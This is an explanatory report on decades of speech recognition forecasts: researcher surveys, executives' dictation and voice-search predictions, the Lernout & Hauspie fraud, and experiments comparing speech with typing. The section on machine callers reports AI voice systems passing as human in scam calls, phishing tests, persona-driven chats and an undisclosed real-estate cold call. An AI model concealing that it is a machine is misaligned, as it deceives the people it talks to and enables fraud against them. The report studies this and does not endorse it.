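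The respondents were not a random sample either. In 1997 and 2003, just under half of the attendees returned the form. In 2015, the workshop had record attendance and the organisers promoted the survey on social media, but only 61 people responded. Nobody knows how the attendees who didn't respond would have answered. Moore and Marxer note that 62% of the 2021 respondents signed their names and take this as a sign of diligence. It could also mean that the 21 were the keenest. In the earlier surveys, the share who signed had no clear relation to the share who said "never".

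Respondents also favored round dates. The most popular dates fell between 2005 and 2010 in the 1997 survey and between 2010 and 2015 in the 2003 survey, but in each of the first four surveys a smaller group chose 2050. In 2021, five of the twelve original statements had a median of exactly 2030, including undetected machine callers, voice control in cars and automatic records of parliament. Researchers probably did not have separate reasons for expecting all of these in the same year. They probably used 2030 to mean about ten years away and 2050 to mean after their own careers.

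A few respondents gave joke answers, which can distort averages. Moore's 2005 paper used means and reported that automatic television captions had moved from about thirty years away in 1997 to fifteen in 2003. But one person in 1997 had jokingly answered 3001. About 75 people gave a date for captions, so removing this answer lowers the 1997 mean from 2031 to about 2018, the same as the 2003 mean. By this estimate, the joke accounts for the whole shift. The median, which a single extreme answer barely affects, went from 2010 to 2012.

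### Ten years away, five times running

Voice control in cars is the clearest example of a forecast whose predicted date kept moving later. The survey statement was that voice-enabled command, control and communication would become as common in cars as intermittent wipers, power windows or power door locks.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2007 | 2012 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
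| Years ahead of the survey | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| "Never" | 8% | 9% | 10% | 3% | 0% |

*Figures from Moore and Marxer.*

Between the 1997 and 2021 surveys, the predicted wait for the event shrank by one year. One respondent in 1997 anticipated this, answering every statement with "in 10 years" and adding that this was "valid 25 years ago, and will remain valid for the next 25 years".

The round-number habit partly explains the pattern, but respondents also seem to have raised the standard over time. Moore's online timeline, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, records that Ford and the speech company Nuance announced improvements to a factory-installed voice system in January 2010. Five years later, respondents still put the event a decade off. They said it would happen once recognisers could cope with problems like overlapping speech and competing noise, according to the earlier,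 2016 edition of Moore and Marxer's survey paper. Presumably they meant a system that understands the driver at speed with passengers talking, not just one with a microphone button on the steering wheel.

A misprint makes television captions seem to recede as well. The published table gives the 1997 forecast as +3 years, but the median was 2010, which is 13 years after 1997. The 2016 and 2023 editions both contain the error. The column therefore begins with 3, 9 and 11 years, as if researchers had discovered the problem was much harder than they thought. The correct distances are 13, 9, 11, 8 and 4 years, which show captions getting closer at a fairly reasonable pace.

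### Events the researchers put too far away

The same people expected their own methods to last much longer than they did. In 2003 Moore added two statements to the survey, that most recognisers would completely abandon hidden Markov models, then the standard design, and that they would abandon n-grams, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences in a large body of text. In the 2009 survey, 29% of respondents said that recognisers would never abandon hidden Markov models, and 35% said the same of n-grams. The median predicted dates were 2033 for hidden Markov models and 2045 for n-grams.

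Microsoft's neural-network result on telephone conversations came out two years later. By 2015 only 9% of respondents said "never" to either statement, and by 2021 nobody did.

Microsoft's 2011 system was a hybrid that kept the hidden Markov model, so it did not fulfil the forecast. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021) describes how the field moved over the following decade from these hybrids to "end-to-end" networks, which learn to go from sound to text directly. It probably took until the early 2020s for most systems to drop the hidden Markov model, though the date depends on whether one counts research systems or those in service. On that dating, the 2009 median was about ten years too late, and the people who answered "never" were wrong.

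Moore compared the 2009 answers with each respondent's years in the field and found no correlation between experience and optimism or pessimism. The respondents were specialists judging tools that they used every day and that no alternative had outperformed, which helps explain why a third of them thought the tools were permanent.

Human-level transcription shows a similar lag. Respondents estimated when recognition accuracy would equal that of the average individual human transcriber, and their median answers, in survey order, were 2020, 2030, 2035, 2030 and 2030. In January 2016, soon after the fourth survey, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang, said that parity was within three years, and the company announced it that same year. If Microsoft's result on telephone calls counts, the 2015 median was 14 years too late and the 2009 median 19 years too late.

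By 2021 the parity claim was five years old and the respondents almost certainly knew of it, yet their median was still 2030. This is most likely because they did not accept a score on one test as an answer to a statement that mentioned no test. Hannun took the same view that year, writing that machines had passed professional transcribers on the two most studied benchmarks, but "in most settings humans understand speech better than machines do".

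### The original statements in 2026

All twelve statements are now 29 years old, and nine of them had median dates in 1997 that have already passed.

| Statement, shortened | 1997 median | 2021 median | Position in late 2026 | Is the wording arguable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2020 | True since about 2008 | No |
| Most telephone menus accept speech | 2002 | 2021 | Unsettled; 18% of call centres with menus in 2012 | No |
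| TV captioning is automatic and pervasive | 2010 | 2025 | Partly true | Yes: how much is "pervasive"? |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2022 | True since the late 2010s | No |
| Booking flights by talking to a machine on the phone is the norm | 2007 | 2030 | False | No |
| A caller can talk to a machine for ten minutes without noticing | 2050 | 2030 | Several minutes on record | Yes: one caller, or most? |
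| Voice control is as common in cars as power windows | 2007 | 2030 | True of fitted equipment, doubtful for use | Yes: fitted, or used? |
| No more need for speech research | Never | 2100 | False | No |
| Hoarseness is a leading cause of time off work | Never | 2070 | False | No |
| Courts and parliaments are transcribed automatically | 2020 | 2030 | Partly true, with human editors | Yes: may a person correct the draft? |
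| A court rejects a recording because nobody can prove whether a person or a computer spoke | 2020 | 2025 | No case established | Slightly: a proven fake would not count |
| Recognition equals the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | True on some tests since 2016 | Yes: on which recordings? |

*Medians from Moore and Marxer.*

Two statements are clearly true and three are clearly false. Five depend on how one reads the wording, and two need evidence that is hard to find. So even with fixed wording, a forecaster and a critic could disagree about nearly half the list.

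The predictions that clearly came true did so late. Microsoft included speech recognition in Windows Vista in January 2007, seven years after the median date that respondents to the 1997 survey gave for dictation on PCs. Voice recognition at home came about a decade later than they expected, with the general release of Amazon's Echo speaker in June 2015.

Respondents did not always notice when a prediction had come true. In 2009, two years after Windows Vista shipped with dictation, the median date for dictation on most new PCs was still 2015. Respondents may have been thinking of dictation that people actually used. At the 1997 workshop, many attendees were confident that the software would reach most PCs but much less sure that anyone would choose to use it. In 2003, Moore added a statement that translating telephones would let two people talk without sharing a language. Its median date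 in the 2021 survey was 2034, although Microsoft had launched Skype Translator in December 2014.

#### Television captions

Until the mid-2010s, people produced live captions on American television, either by typing on a stenographer's machine or by repeating the programme's words into a recogniser trained on their voice. Some newsrooms fed the presenter's script into the captions instead. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026) reports that fully automatic recognition has increasingly replaced human captioners over the past decade, and that viewers have complained a great deal about its quality.

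Thompson and colleagues tested whether the complaints about automatic captions were justified. They showed 70 clips recorded from live television to 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. Each clip had either its original broadcast captions or automatic captions from a company that supplies them to broadcasters. When the captions were synchronised with the sound, viewers rated the two almost the same on a seven-point scale, 5.1 for broadcast and 5.2 for automatic. With realistic delays, the automatic captions scored much higher (4.8 against 3.7), because they ran about two seconds behind the sound, while the broadcast captions typically ran seven to twelve seconds behind.

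The word error rates were 33.8% for the broadcast captions and 17.2% for the automatic ones. Live captions often omit whole stretches of speech, so the higher rate does not mean that people mishear a third of television. The broadcast captions scored slightly higher on NER, a measure that trained evaluators score by hand, accounting for punctuation, speaker labels and the seriousness of each error. But only 11 of the 70 broadcast clips and 4 of the 70 automatic ones reached 98, the score that counts as good.

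So automatic captions are now about as good as the captions they replace, though both are mostly poor. One weakness of the comparison is that Thompson and colleagues couldn't know how each broadcast caption was made, but they thought people had probably made most of them. If so, automatic captioning was not yet "pervasive" on live American television.

Elsewhere, adoption of automatic captions is mixed. *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* describes broadcasters on several continents turning to fully automatic captions, which are now used alongside human ones. *Television and on-demand programme services* (2026), a report from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes streaming services as increasingly exploring automated subtitling, with continuing human oversight to maintain quality. On this evidence, the 2021 respondents' date of 2025 was a little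 early. The 1997 date of 2010 was far too early for television but close for online video, since Google introduced machine captions on YouTube in November 2009.

#### Machine callers

In the 1997, 2003 and 2009 surveys, the median date for a machine to hold a ten-minute phone call without being detected was 2050, and about a third of respondents each time said "never". The median fell to 2035 in the 2015 survey and 2030 in the 2021 survey.

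The best controlled evidence suggests that people listening for a machine can still recognize one quickly. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 28 volunteers recorded short conversations with nine voice systems from 2025, and 397 people then judged whether the second speaker was human. They judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The researchers excluded conversations in which a system said it was a machine, which made the test easier for the systems.

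Listeners who only hear a clip do much worse. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people sorted 16 scam-call excerpts into human and AI voices and scored below chance, often because they mistook real people for machines. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* also reports that people found most of the AI voices it tested highly human-like. A synthetic voice reading a good script can evidently pass as human. Sounding human throughout a conversation is harder, though the difficulty isn't mainly with the words. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that judges in typed chats took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona.

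Someone answering an ordinary phone call, unlike someone in a laboratory test, isn't looking for a machine. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes how a radio host in Brisbane took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who had rung about property, was software. In the experiment behind *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people talked with an AI agent without being told what it was, and afterwards said how long they had taken to notice. Some noticed within half a minute, and at least one never did. Some of the clues, such as a figure on the screen that never moved, would not exist on a telephone.

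Moore wrote that it would be "possible" to talk for more than ten minutes without realising the other party was a machine. One fooled caller would satisfy that wording, and it would be surprising if nobody had been fooled for that long by late 2026. If most callers must be fooled, the 2025 systems fell well short. On either reading, 2050 now looks about twenty years too late, and the "never" answers look even less accurate.

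#### Cars, courts and disputed recordings

In most new cars the driver can give spoken commands through the car's own system or a connected phone. The forecast has therefore probably come true for equipment, though some years after 2007, the date researchers gave in 1997. Whether it has come true for use is doubtful, because many drivers never speak to their cars, while people use power windows without thinking about it. A 2013 study for the American Automobile Association, listed in Moore's timeline, suggested that voice systems create a safety risk by mentally distracting drivers.

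In 2015, respondents gave dates from 2000 to 2097 for the statement about courts, public inquiries and parliaments. That spread probably reflects different readings of the word "automatically" more than different views of the technology. The lower house of Japan's parliament has used speech recognition to draft its record since 2011, and human editors correct the drafts. The statement would be true there if a draft counts, but false almost everywhere if no person can be responsible for the record, especially in courts, where people may later dispute a single word. Moore and Marxer's respondents named the need for highly reliable transcripts as the main difficulty.

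The prediction about a disputed recording differs from the others because a single judge could fulfil it. A ruling that rejects a recording after experts show it is synthetic would not count, because the experts would have proved that it was not real. One respondent in 1997 believed that such a case had already happened in 1990, and the median forecast in the 2021 survey was 2025. No ruling has clearly fulfilled the prediction.

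#### Which errors went which way

The 1997 respondents mostly predicted dates that were too early for the everyday use of products such as dictation on PCs, voice control at home and speech in telephone menus. They predicted 2002 for telephone menus, but a trade survey ten years later found that only 18% of call centres with automated menus combined them with speech recognition. Their dates for what the best machines could do were too late, if the parity result and the machine callers count.

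Hannun repeats the common saying that short-term technology predictions tend to be too optimistic and long-term ones too pessimistic, which fits this pattern. The usual explanation is that people draw a straight line while progress follows an upward curve, so the line starts above the curve and ends below it. The surveys can't confirm this because the events respondents expected soon were nearly all products and the ones they expected much later were nearly all feats of ability, so the effect of the forecast's distance can't be separated from the effect of the kind of event. The product delays also have a simpler explanation. Respondents repeatedly said that a speech product might work and still lose to something people liked better, as happened with booking flights by phone once websites could do it.

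### Hannun's forecasts for 2030

Hannun published a separate set of forecasts in August 2021, a few months before the last survey. They are a useful comparison because they come from one researcher who gave reasons, and because their 2030 deadline is close enough to check whether they are on track.

Hannun's boldest prediction was that by the end of the decade automatic recognition would do 99% of transcription, including captions, interviews and lectures, while people checked quality and handled the difficult recordings. Hannun didn't specify whether the 99% refers to minutes of speech, number of jobs or money. If it refers to minutes and includes every automatically captioned online video, the forecast has very likely come true already, but 99% of spending is much harder to reach. At the 2022 prices in the Switchboard comparison, a minute of transcription cost 3.3 cents by machine and $1.25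 from the cheaper of the two most accurate human services. If machines did 99 of every 100 minutes, people would still receive more than a quarter of the spending.

People are still involved in the parts of the market where errors matter most. 3Play Media, a captioning company that sells human review, said in 2025 that such review remained essential for meeting accessibility standards and that accuracy on recorded English was levelling off. The company has an interest in saying so, but Ofcom's findings support the same conclusion. This is consistent with Hannun's expectation that people would stay on as checkers. Even with 99% automatic transcription, many transcribers could still be employed.

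Outsiders may also struggle to find out how much of a service is automatic. In 2009 the BBC reported that call-centre staff in South Africa and the Philippines had transcribed most of the voicemails handled by SpinVox, a British company that sold speech-to-text conversion. According to Moore's timeline, SpinVox called the claims incorrect and said the true proportion was highly confidential.

Hannun also predicted that researchers would stop publishing papers whose only result is a lower word error rate on a familiar benchmark. Hannun argued that such gains no longer tracked practical value, and considered one remedy, a "semantic error rate" that would measure errors in meaning instead of words. The field has moved roughly in that direction. Researchers created several of the 2026 evaluations, including those of banking calls and medical consultations, because they thought word error rate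 was hiding the errors that matter.

The forecast about voice assistants has been the least accurate. Hannun expected them to improve "incrementally, not fundamentally". Hannun saw language understanding, rather than speech recognition, as the remaining bottleneck. Assistants would have to keep up a conversation, use the context of earlier turns and answer questions on any subject. Hannun thought these problems might be as hard as general intelligence and did not expect anyone to solve them by 2030.

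Hannun diagnosed the problem well but was wrong about when it would be solved. Li and colleagues found that the 2025 voice systems came close to human levels in logical coherence and in remembering what had been said earlier, and concluded that understanding was no longer the main obstacle to sounding human. The remaining faults were in rhythm, stress, emotion and manner. The conversations lasted under a minute, so they don't show that a system can follow a long discussion. Still, the systems could already handle much of what Hannun had expected to still be unsolved about five years later.

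The 21 people who answered Moore's last survey predicted that a machine would be able to pass for human for ten minutes in 2030. On this question, their round number was more accurate than the careful argument of one expert, Hannun, who correctly identified what was holding assistants back but assumed it would continue to do so. The 2009 respondents who expected hidden Markov models to last forever had made much the same mistake.

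## Speaking instead of typing: dictation and voice search

The researchers in Moore's surveys mostly expected everyday products too early. Executives and futurists publicly made the same mistake about the same products, and their favourite forecast was that people would talk to their computers instead of typing. Whether that happens depends on what millions of people choose to do as well as on what the software can do. Several of the best-known versions of this forecast are misquotations, and the original wording is often more modest.

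### What the forecasters actually said

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made the forecast most often. Elon University's database of old predictions includes one from his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, in which he expected computers to make sense of arbitrary sentences within ten years. He made two more within a week in 1997. On 1 October he said that within ten years "we will have perfected speech recognition" well enough for it to become a standard part of the interface, alongside the keyboard and mouse (Schreiber, *Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition*). Five days later he told a conference run by the research firm Gartner that people would not recognise the PC in five years, "because speech will have come into the interface" (Gates, 1997, *Remarks by Bill Gates*). In the same sentence he predicted flat screens, which arrived more or less on time.

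Neither statement is a prediction that the keyboard will disappear. Journalists and critics tended to report stronger claims. *Speak Now, or Hold Your PC* (Forbes, 1997) described Gates as predicting that speech would soon be the main way to control a PC.

The blogger Matthew Thomas later collected the claims Gates had made since 1997. Tilkov (2005), in *See BillG follow the DRY Principle*, reproduces Thomas's summary, which lists 17 predicted years for speech recognition to become mainstream, plus "Windows XP". The years range from 2001 to 2015 and move back and forth rather than steadily later, probably in part because Thomas used "mainstream" for claims about different things.

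When Gates spoke to Gartner again in March 2004, he expected that within ten years "Your PC, you'll dictate to it", according to InternetNews' *2014*. The interviewer asked why Microsoft was then putting so much effort into pens for tablet computers. Gates answered with one of the main obstacles to his own forecast, which was that taking notes aloud would annoy other people in many situations, such as meetings.

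The easiest forecast to check came in February 2008, when Gates told students at Carnegie Mellon University that in five years there would be "more searches done through speech than through the keyboard" (Gates 2008, *College Tour*). CBS News' *Microsoft Says Goodbye To Keyboards* and Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008) had headlines that went further than the talk. Gates had said, "I'm not saying that the keyboard goes away", and had called it a very nice way to work with text for anyone with free hands and a table. He also joked that computer scientists had missed the date for good speech recognition by only a couple of decades.

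Gates told the students that speech recognition had now reached a "magic threshold". He had used the same phrase in an interview, apparently from a few years earlier, that Microsoft's *Bill Gates on Speech Recognition* quotes. He said then that the technology had not yet reached the threshold at which it would beat the keyboard, and that it was "hard to pick a date". He gave no error rate for the threshold either time, so nobody could have checked whether the technology had crossed it.

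Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had founded a dictation company in 1982, gave a more precise forecast. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2009 people would create the majority of text with continuous dictation software, which would be far more accurate than human transcribers. In his 2010 self-assessment, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he marked this prediction "Partially correct" while conceding that dictation did not account for the majority of text. His evidence was that two free phone apps had become popular in December 2009. This showed that dictation software was available, but the forecast was about how much text people would dictate, so it was wrong as worded.

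Kurzweil calculated that 86% of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct or essentially correct. Luu, a software engineer who scored the predictions of well-known futurists, arrived at 7% using a different list, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Luu blamed the errors mainly on Kurzweil's assumption that growth would be exponential or faster in almost every field. Luu also objected that Kurzweil rounds facts up in his own favour, and Kurzweil's grade for his dictation prediction looks like an example. Luu was kinder to Gates and other early Microsoft leaders, finding their timing too vague to score but their general picture of the future remarkably accurate.

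#### Half of all searches

The most repeated forecast is that "50% of searches will be voice searches by 2020". Its source seems to be Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, but his forecast also included images. VentureBeat's *AI expert predicts half of web searches will soon be speech and images* (2014) reports that he told a meetup in September 2014 that Baidu expected half of queries to be "on speech or images" in five years, and that one in ten of Baidu's queries already came through speech.

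The popular version leaves out images and moves the date from 2019 to 2020. It also omits that Ng worked for a company whose users were mostly in China, and VentureBeat's point that speech is valuable in countries where many people can't read. Marketing articles often credited the forecast to comScore, an audience-measurement company, which made an executive's guess look like a statistical projection.

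Market analysts predicted revenue no better than Gates and Ng predicted users' habits. Moore's timeline records a 2008 forecast that sales of speech recognition products would reach about $7.5 billion by 2010. In 2016 another firm, MarketsandMarkets, estimated the 2015 speech recognition market at $3.73 billion. The two firms may have defined the market differently, but on these figures the market in 2015 was about half the size predicted for 2010.

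| Forecast, shortened | Made | Due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates: speech has come into the PC's interface | 1997 | 2002 | Available in Microsoft Office from 2001 |
| Gates: perfected, and a standard part of the interface | 1997 | 2007 | Built into Windows from January 2007, far from perfected |
| Kurzweil: most text is dictated | 1999 | 2009 | False |
| Gates: you dictate to your PC and talk with your phone | 2004 | 2014 | Possible on most new devices, uncommon on PCs |
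| Gates: more searches by speech than by keyboard | 2008 | 2013 | False |
| Ng: half of queries by speech or image | 2014 | 2019 | Almost certainly false |

*Wording from Gates, Schreiber, Kurzweil, InternetNews, Gates and VentureBeat.*

The forecasts about what a machine would offer came out roughly right, and those about how much people would use it failed.

### Dictation on sale, and the fall of Lernout & Hauspie

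Early dictation programs made the user pause after every word. Dragon Systems, a Massachusetts company founded by Jim and Janet Baker, removed that requirement in June 1997 with NaturallySpeaking, and IBM followed within months with a cheaper program, ViaVoice. Computers had previously been too slow, and Kurzweil (1999) wrote that personal computers had only just become fast enough for fully continuous speech.

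Dictation software that worked at normal speaking speed went on sale in 1997, and companies soon bundled it with office software. Lotus included ViaVoice, Corel included NaturallySpeaking, and Microsoft built dictation into Office XP in 2001. Millions of people therefore owned a dictation program they had never chosen, so the number of copies on people's computers is a very poor measure of how many people dictated.

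Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian speech company, was the industry's great success in those years. It bought Kurzweil's company in 1997 and soon formed an alliance with Microsoft. In the spring of 2000 it agreed to buy Dragon for about $580 million in its own shares. Its reported sales in South Korea had risen from under $100,000 in the first quarter of 1999 to about $59 million in the first quarter of 2000. In August the *Wall Street Journal* contacted companies that Lernout & Hauspie had named as Korean customers, and several said they had bought little or nothing. The company sought protection from its creditors in November 2000, and a Belgian court declared it bankrupt in October 2001. According to Moore's timeline, a court sentenced both founders and two other former executives in 2010 to three years in prison and two more years on probation for artificially inflating revenue. The Bakers,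 who had sold Dragon for shares, sued their adviser Goldman Sachs and lost.

The company's collapse doesn't show that nobody wanted speech recognition, though people sometimes cite it as proof. A company with invented sales will fail whether its real market is large or small, and the invented Korean sales were mostly licences, not boxed dictation software. At the end of 2001, the American software company ScanSoft bought the speech business, including Dragon, for about $40 million. That price reflects a bankruptcy auction after a stock market crash as much as it reflects demand.

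IBM is a better test of demand, because its accounts were not in question and it had good technology, a famous name and a low price. In 2003 it handed distribution of its desktop ViaVoice programs to ScanSoft. Dictation survived as a business. ScanSoft renamed itself Nuance and released new versions of Dragon for years, and doctors, lawyers and people who could not use their hands kept buying them. Most office workers, the people the forecasts were about, did not buy dictation software.

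The fraud did damage forecasting in one way, because from 1998 to the summer of 2000 anyone looking for evidence that speech recognition was taking off could point to a listed company whose revenue appeared to be growing rapidly.

### What each error costs

Dictation is faster than typing before corrections, since many people speak at 150 words a minute and few can type at half that speed. But in the late 1990s, people dictating to a desktop computer spent longer finding and fixing errors than speaking.

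Suppose someone dictates at 100 words a minute, the software gets 5% of words wrong, and each repair takes ten seconds. Speaking 100 words takes 60 seconds. Repairing five errors takes another 50. The 100 words have therefore taken 110 seconds, which is about 55 usable words a minute. At 15% errors, the repairs take 150 seconds, the total is 210, and the speed falls to about 29. In general:

usable words per minute = 60 / (60/*s* + *e* × *r*)

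Here *s* is the speaking speed in words per minute, *e* is the share of words that need a repair, and *r* is the number of seconds each repair takes.

| Errors | 5 seconds per repair | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 44 | 29 | 17 |
| 10% | 55 | 38 | 23 |
| 5% | 71 | 55 | 38 |
| 2% | 86 | 75 | 60 |

*Usable words per minute for someone speaking at 100 words a minute.*

The formula also gives the error rate below which dictation is faster than typing. If each repair takes ten seconds, that rate is 24% of words for someone who types 20 words a minute, 9% at 40 words a minute and 1.5% at 80. A slow typist could therefore have gained from the programs of the late 1990s, while a fast one might not gain even from a very good recogniser today. The office workers who produce the most text tend to type fast, so dictation had to be most accurate for its largest market.

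Speaking faster doesn't help much. If 5% of words are wrong and each takes ten seconds to fix, speaking at 150 words a minute instead of 100 raises output from 55 to 67 usable words a minute. Halving the error rate while still speaking at 100 raises it to 71. At 15% errors, even someone who could speak infinitely fast would produce only 40 usable words a minute.

Ten seconds per error may be too low an estimate, because repairs can introduce new errors. Larson and Mowatt (2003), in *Speech error correction*, report that 32% of corrections fix a problem that an earlier correction created. At that rate, 100 original errors need about 147 repairs, so the time per original error rises from 10 seconds to nearly 15, and the person in the first example drops from 55 words a minute to 45.

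Spoken corrections fail because people usually repeat a misheard word slowly and with exaggerated care, unlike the speech the recogniser learned from. They also say it alone, without the surrounding words the software relies on. After a failure or two, most switch to the keyboard. In July 2006, a Microsoft product manager ran into trouble with corrections while demonstrating dictation for the coming Windows Vista to financial analysts. According to Moore's timeline, "Dear Mom" came out as "Dear Aunt, let's set so double the killer delete select all". The last few words are evidently attempts to correct the text, which the software typed into the letter.

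### Two experiments, seventeen years apart

Clare-Marie Karat and colleagues at IBM measured the problem in *Patterns of Entry and Correction in Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition Systems* (1999). They gave 24 people training and practice on commercial dictation programs, three products in all. The participants then copied set texts and composed new ones, both by voice and with a keyboard and mouse, and the researchers counted finished words per minute after corrections.

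| Task | Voice | Keyboard and mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a text | 13.6 | 32.5 |
| Composing a text | 7.8 | 19.0 |

*Corrected words per minute in the experiment by Karat and colleagues.*

Typing was about 2.4 times as fast as dictation at both tasks. Copying by voice took 4.4 seconds per finished word. Saying a word takes 0.6 seconds at 100 words a minute, so nearly all the rest must have gone on checking, correcting and giving commands. Human Factors International, a usability consultancy, summarized this study and two others from the same year. It attributed developers' reluctance to use speech for input to unreliable recognition and to corrections that could produce more errors.

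The participants were beginners in a single session, and beginners are bad at correcting errors. Experienced users would have done better, perhaps much better. But the first session matters a great deal for forecasting adoption, because someone who produces 14 words a minute by dictation and 32 by typing has little reason to try dictation again.

The more recent experiment reversed the result. Sherry Ruan and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, first published *Speech Is 3x Faster than Typing for English and Mandarin Text Entry on Mobile Devices* in 2016. Participants entered short phrases on an iPhone, either by typing on its touchscreen keyboard or by speaking to Baidu's Deep Speech 2. In the final version of the paper, English speakers entered 153 words a minute by voice and 52 by keyboard, while Mandarin speakers entered 123 and 43. With voice, 5.3% of what people entered needed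 correction, compared with 11.2% on the keyboard, but slightly more errors remained in the finished text (1.3% against 0.8%).

This is a large and believable effect, and it fits the formula. The recogniser was far better than those of 1999, and the keyboard was far worse than a desktop one. The comparison also favoured speech because the room was quiet, the phrases were short, and the participants were reading words that somebody else had chosen. The test used Baidu's recogniser, and Ng, who had forecast the rise of spoken queries two years earlier, co-wrote the paper. Ruan and colleagues described the figures as an upper bound for both methods.

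The most important difference between the phone experiment and ordinary use is that participants copied text, while people almost always write their own messages. Kurzweil dictated part of his 1999 book at around 100 words a minute, but admitted that he did not get 100 words written each minute, "since I change my mind a lot". In the IBM experiment, composing on a keyboard took about 1.3 seconds per word longer than copying. Adding that delay to both English results from the phone experiment lowers speech to about 35 words a minute and typing to about 24. Speech is still faster, but by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2.9. This is a rough estimate, because the delay comes from different people using different machines. It suggests why speech that is "three times faster" in a laboratory may not feel that way to someone answering a friend.

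In the IBM figures, composing by voice took 3.3 seconds per word longer than copying by voice, a much bigger gap than on the keyboard. The participants may have found it harder to think and talk to a machine at the same time, or the software may have made more errors on their own hesitant sentences than on text they read aloud fluently.

### What people do with their voices

Phones gave speech input its best chance because they have microphones and poor keyboards, and their owners are often walking. Xconomy's *Waiting for the Speakularity* (2012) reported that dictation from Google, Nuance and Apple worked well for reminders, text messages and short emails but could not handle continuous speech. Short messages suit an imperfect recogniser. If each word has a 1% chance of being wrong, a ten-word message has no errors about nine times in ten, but a 200-word note only about one time in eight.

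Spoken questions were harder, since the phone also had to understand them. In June 2012, the investment bank Piper Jaffray tested Apple's Siri with 1,600 common searches. According to Moore's timeline, its success rate was 62% on a loud street and 68% somewhere quieter. The difference was only six points, so most of the failures on the street had causes other than traffic noise.

#### The share of searches

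Search companies seldom publish how many queries people speak. The best-known figure came in May 2016, when Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that voice accounted for 20% of queries in Google's mobile app and on Android devices in the United States. Gates had expected voice to overtake the keyboard by 2013. Pichai's figure covered only phones and similar devices, where voice search is most common. People using office computers type nearly all their searches, so the share across all devices must have been lower.

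Ng's forecast also counted image searches. Google said in October 2024 that people were making nearly 20 billion visual searches a month with Lens, its image search tool, and a few months later that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year. If the second figure includes the first, images made up about 5%. Even if people had spoken a fifth of their Google searches that year, which seems generous, speech and images together would have reached about a quarter, five years after Ng's deadline. Baidu's users may have been different, but Baidu would have needed to go from one spoken query in ten to nearly half.

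#### Assistants, speakers and shopping

Spoken assistants did become common. The Pew Research Center found in 2017 that 46% of American adults used one, mostly on a phone, and that the most common reason was hands-free use. Smart speakers spread fast after Amazon put its Echo on general sale in 2015. Edison Research found that about a third of American adults owned one by 2022. After that the share hardly moved.

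People mostly use these speakers to play music, set timers, check the weather and ask simple questions. These uses have a high error tolerance because the requests are short, the speaker's answer reveals any mistake at once, and correcting it takes one more sentence. Hardly any of them replaced typing, since before the Echo people wound a kitchen timer or turned on a radio.

Forecasts for shopping assumed that the habit of speaking to devices would carry over. In 2018 the consultancy OC&C predicted that Americans would buy $40 billion of goods by voice in 2022, up from $2 billion a year. Later in 2018 the technology news site The Information reported that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, and that about nine in ten of those buyers had not done it again. A spoken order takes only a few words, but a wrong one means returning a parcel, and a buyer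 can't glance over ten prices when a machine reads them aloud. The lack of voice shopping was expensive for Amazon, which had sold speakers cheaply partly in the hope of later purchases. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

None of this meets the standard for adoption, since even Pew's 46% included anyone who used a voice assistant at all. The share who dictate text is surely much smaller, and the adoption date remains open.

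### Other reasons people kept typing

Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because typing remained the norm on desktop computers while error rates fell by well over half. In 2008 Techdirt argued that offices would be unbearably noisy if everyone dictated, and that typing lets people work privately. Speech Technology's *Bill Opens the Gates for Speech* quoted Ri Pierce-Grove, an analyst at the research firm Datamonitor, who thought the keyboard and mouse had too many advantages to vanish and expected people to move comfortably between several ways of working. Pierce-Grove, whose forecast was the best of these but the least quoted, also agreed with Gates that speech would appeal most on mobile devices.

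The evidence on embarrassment is fairly strong. Moore's timeline includes a 2016 survey by the research firm Creative Strategies in which only 3% of iPhone owners were comfortable using Siri in public. Siri was five years old by then, and most of these people already had it on their phones. Whispering is an obvious workaround, but it made some products far less accurate in tests by Mansoor and colleagues.

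People also worried about where the recordings went. Scientific American reported that Nuance kept the millions of speech samples people sent through its free iPhone app and used them to test its recognition methods. According to the entry for January 2013 in Moore's timeline, IBM banned Siri from its network because it feared its employees' spoken questions might be stored somewhere. Such worries could stop a bank or law firm from allowing dictation, however accurate it was. They probably had less effect on private users, who later put microphones in their homes.

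Shared rooms rule out dictation for many people during much of the day, but they can't be the main reason people still type. Millions of office workers had a room to themselves in 2020 and 2021, and typing seems to have remained the norm among them.

The last explanation is that much of the work on a document consists of moving a sentence, deleting half of another and looking for a better word. A hand on a mouse can point to the place, while a voice has to describe it. Gates partly conceded this in 2008 when he praised the keyboard for text. The IBM experiment also supports it, since the gap between composing and copying was much wider by voice than by keyboard. Correcting recognition errors and editing by voice are the same problem at different scales, because in both cases the speaker has to tell the machine which words to change. Together they seem to explain why people still type on desktops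 better than privacy does. On phones, the keyboard is bad enough that speech is faster, and embarrassment is probably the bigger reason people still type.

### Dictation tools built on language models

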